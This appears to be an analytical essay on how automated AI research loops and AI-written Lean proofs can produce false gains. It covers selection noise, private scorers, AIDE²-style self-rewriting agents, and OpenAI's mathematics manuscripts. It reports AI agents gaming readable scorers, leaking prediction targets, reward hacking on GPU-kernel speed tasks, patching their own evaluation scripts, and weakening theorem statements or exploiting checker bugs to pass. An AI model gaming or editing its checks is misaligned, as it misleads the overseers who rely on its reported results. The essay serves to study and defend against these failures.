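Narrowing a search does not always waste effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study of agents that develop training methods, most of ten runs settled on a single kind of method part-way through. Work after that point added, on average, only the last fifth of the final score. The agents may have narrowed the search because they had already found most of the possible improvements, or narrowing it may have caused them to miss better methods.

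### How a reused test produces false gains

An experimental score can mislead if agents can see how the test works. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent, warns that such agents are strong enough to game any scorer they can read. Its agents therefore optimise a public score, and the system grades their results on private data. The system keeps the scorers and the private data in a part that the agents cannot change.

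Luck is a problem even if no agent cheats. Suppose 100 versions of a program all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a loop tests each one on 400 questions. If their errors are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The highest of 100 scores lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to have an accuracy of nearly 76%. On new questions it would average 70% again, which is regressional Goodhart with scores that come from a test instead of a judge.

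The loop would also appear to make steady progress. Suppose it tests the versions one at a time and keeps a version only if it beats the best score so far. The second version has a one in two chance of setting a record, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. Ignoring ties, the expected number of "improvements" is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

A test with 1,600 questions would halve the false gain in accuracy, but the expected number of records would stay the same. Real versions of a program tend to get many of the same questions right, so their scores vary less than in this example.

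Keeping the questions private prevents agents from memorising the answers, but the winner's score is still inflated if the loop used that score to choose it. An unbiased estimate requires testing the winner on new, held-out questions.

The same calculation applies to the mathematics result from Si and colleagues, whose searches tried 500 ideas per model on one validation set. If all 500 ideas had only matched the starting code, and the set had just 400 questions, luck would have raised the best score by about 8 points. The search gained 21 points, so most of the improvement is probably real. The lead of 0.6 points over the best student is too small to mean much. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also worked on other data or with larger models.

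*RSIBench-Data* (2026) tested agents that choose training data for other models. In 23 of 24 settings, the agent continued after its best result, and in 18 of those its last attempt scored lower than its best. This does not by itself show that agents get worse if they continue, because luck would usually put the last attempt below the highest-scoring one even if the agent's ability had not changed. A loop can avoid the drop by keeping its best version instead of its latest.

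### Agents that rewrite a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used private scores at two levels. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent, a program that uses a language model to edit code and raise a measured score. An outer agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new version then works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget, sees only public scores, and submits one solution per task. Its grade is the average score of these solutions on private data, and the system keeps the rewrite only if that grade is the highest so far.

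In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The private grade is a held-out check for the research agent but a target for the outer loop, because the outer agent reads the grades of earlier versions and the system selects by them. The seven improvements in 99 attempts exceed the average of 4.2 that luck would produce, but luck alone would produce at least seven about 11% of the time. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can make a worse version the starting point for everything after it.

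The stronger evidence is that the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four benchmarks that were not used for selection. One of these, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

### Experiments with exploitable scores

While Si and colleagues were developing their system, it several times generated ideas that let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict. A model that sees those words can reach a very low loss without learning to predict anything. The researchers responded by revealing one word fragment at a time during the final validation and locking the evaluation settings.

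Srikanth and colleagues measured this kind of failure on a task outside their selection set, in which the agent wrote faster versions of small programs for graphics processors. The agent saw how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into the training code of three larger models to measure how much of the speedup remained. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the engineers' agent. The last two rates differ by only about three cases. The loop had not selected for less reward hacking, and the experiment does not show which rewrites reduced it.

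One of the accepted changes affected the scoring itself. A script for one task marked every test case as failed whenever a single case failed, and the rewritten agent included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was reasonable, but an agent that can repair its scorer may also be able to make it more lenient. Part of the higher grade could also have come from the repair.

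A score with loopholes can still be useful. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to match transcripts of Quran recitations to the correct passages, keeping only changes that raised an imperfect score. On held-out data, the best program did about ten times as well as one that developers had refined for months, and it replaced that program in the application.

### What a proof checker settles

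Mathematical proofs can be checked without sampling noise. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). A person or model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and Lean's central component, the kernel, checks the proof.

Machine-checked proofs used to take people years to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

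A sound proof checker rejects every wrong proof, however many candidates a loop tries, while a fallible judge accepts more wrong proofs as attempts increase. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 300 right. A judge that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 485 proofs, of which 185 (38%) would be wrong. The checker would accept only the 300 correct ones.

An exact check also needs less secrecy. When a task has an exact verifier, *Infinity Machine* uses it for both the public and private scores, although the system reruns it where the agents cannot interfere. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that a proof assistant also reports any error in detail within seconds.

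A proof checker is software and can have bugs, so a loop might pass the check by exploiting one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Developers reduce the risk by running several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

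### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

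OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, confirms that none of the three came with Lean code. Their proofs had not been machine-checked, so the errors do not show a failure of proof checking.

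If the formal code had covered the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected it, because the step with the wrong sign would not follow from the one before. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three withdrawals result from one error, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single error placed at random would more likely than not have been in one of those.

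Lean code also doesn't always cover a paper's main claim. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper had "checked Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

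### Whether the statement says what was meant

Even if the code states the main theorem, the statement may contain a mistake. Xena illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

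When a loop is rewarded for each proof, a statement that is too easy is more dangerous than a false one. Suppose someone adds the condition n < 3 to the statement above. No number is both at least 3 and less than 3, so the new statement is true but has no content, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A generator that writes both the statement and the proof can raise its success rate by weakening its statements. An expert can prevent this by locking in the statement before the search begins.

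Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to write a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, also written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is its proof, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false.

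OpenAI's proof established that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in four dimensions. A committee of five experts spent part of November 2026 comparing the proof's formal definitions with the standard ones. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee found that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

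### Old solutions and missing credit

A proof checker accepts a correct proof even if someone published it decades ago. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. He relied on a website that listed the problems as open, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Particle.news reports in *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* that GPT-5 had found existing papers instead of new proofs, and that Weil deleted his post.

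Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but the "open" label was a poor proxy for novelty. Selection makes this worse, because problems with published solutions are much easier to solve. Suppose a list contains 1,000 problems labeled open, but 50 of them already have published solutions. If a model finds 80% of those solutions and solves 1% of the problems that are really open, it will report about 50 successes, 40 of them old. About 80% of the apparent breakthroughs would therefore be false, even though only 5% of the labels were wrong.

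A proof can also be new and still owe more to earlier work than it first seems. OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, and the model then formalised them, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that the key step of one August result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

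The Yang–Mills committee found a similar problem. On 25 November 2026, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. People who knew the field had to find the omission, because Lean checks only the steps of the argument, and a correct proof can pass without crediting any earlier work.

### True, new and unimportant

A loop could also produce theorems that pass a proof checker but that nobody needs. An equation stating the correct sum of two randomly chosen 50-digit numbers is almost certainly a new theorem, and Lean can check it at once. A loop rewarded for the number of new theorems could produce millions of these. Using a list of problems that mathematicians already care about avoids this, but then people have judged which results matter before the loop starts.

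People may also choose problems because a good check is available. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and eventually treat the rest as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in other ways, so the study does not establish that AI caused all of this.

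Their example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. A program can optimise how well a material conducts ions, because that is a number. Before the search, scientists decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, manufacturing cost or the material's stability inside a battery.
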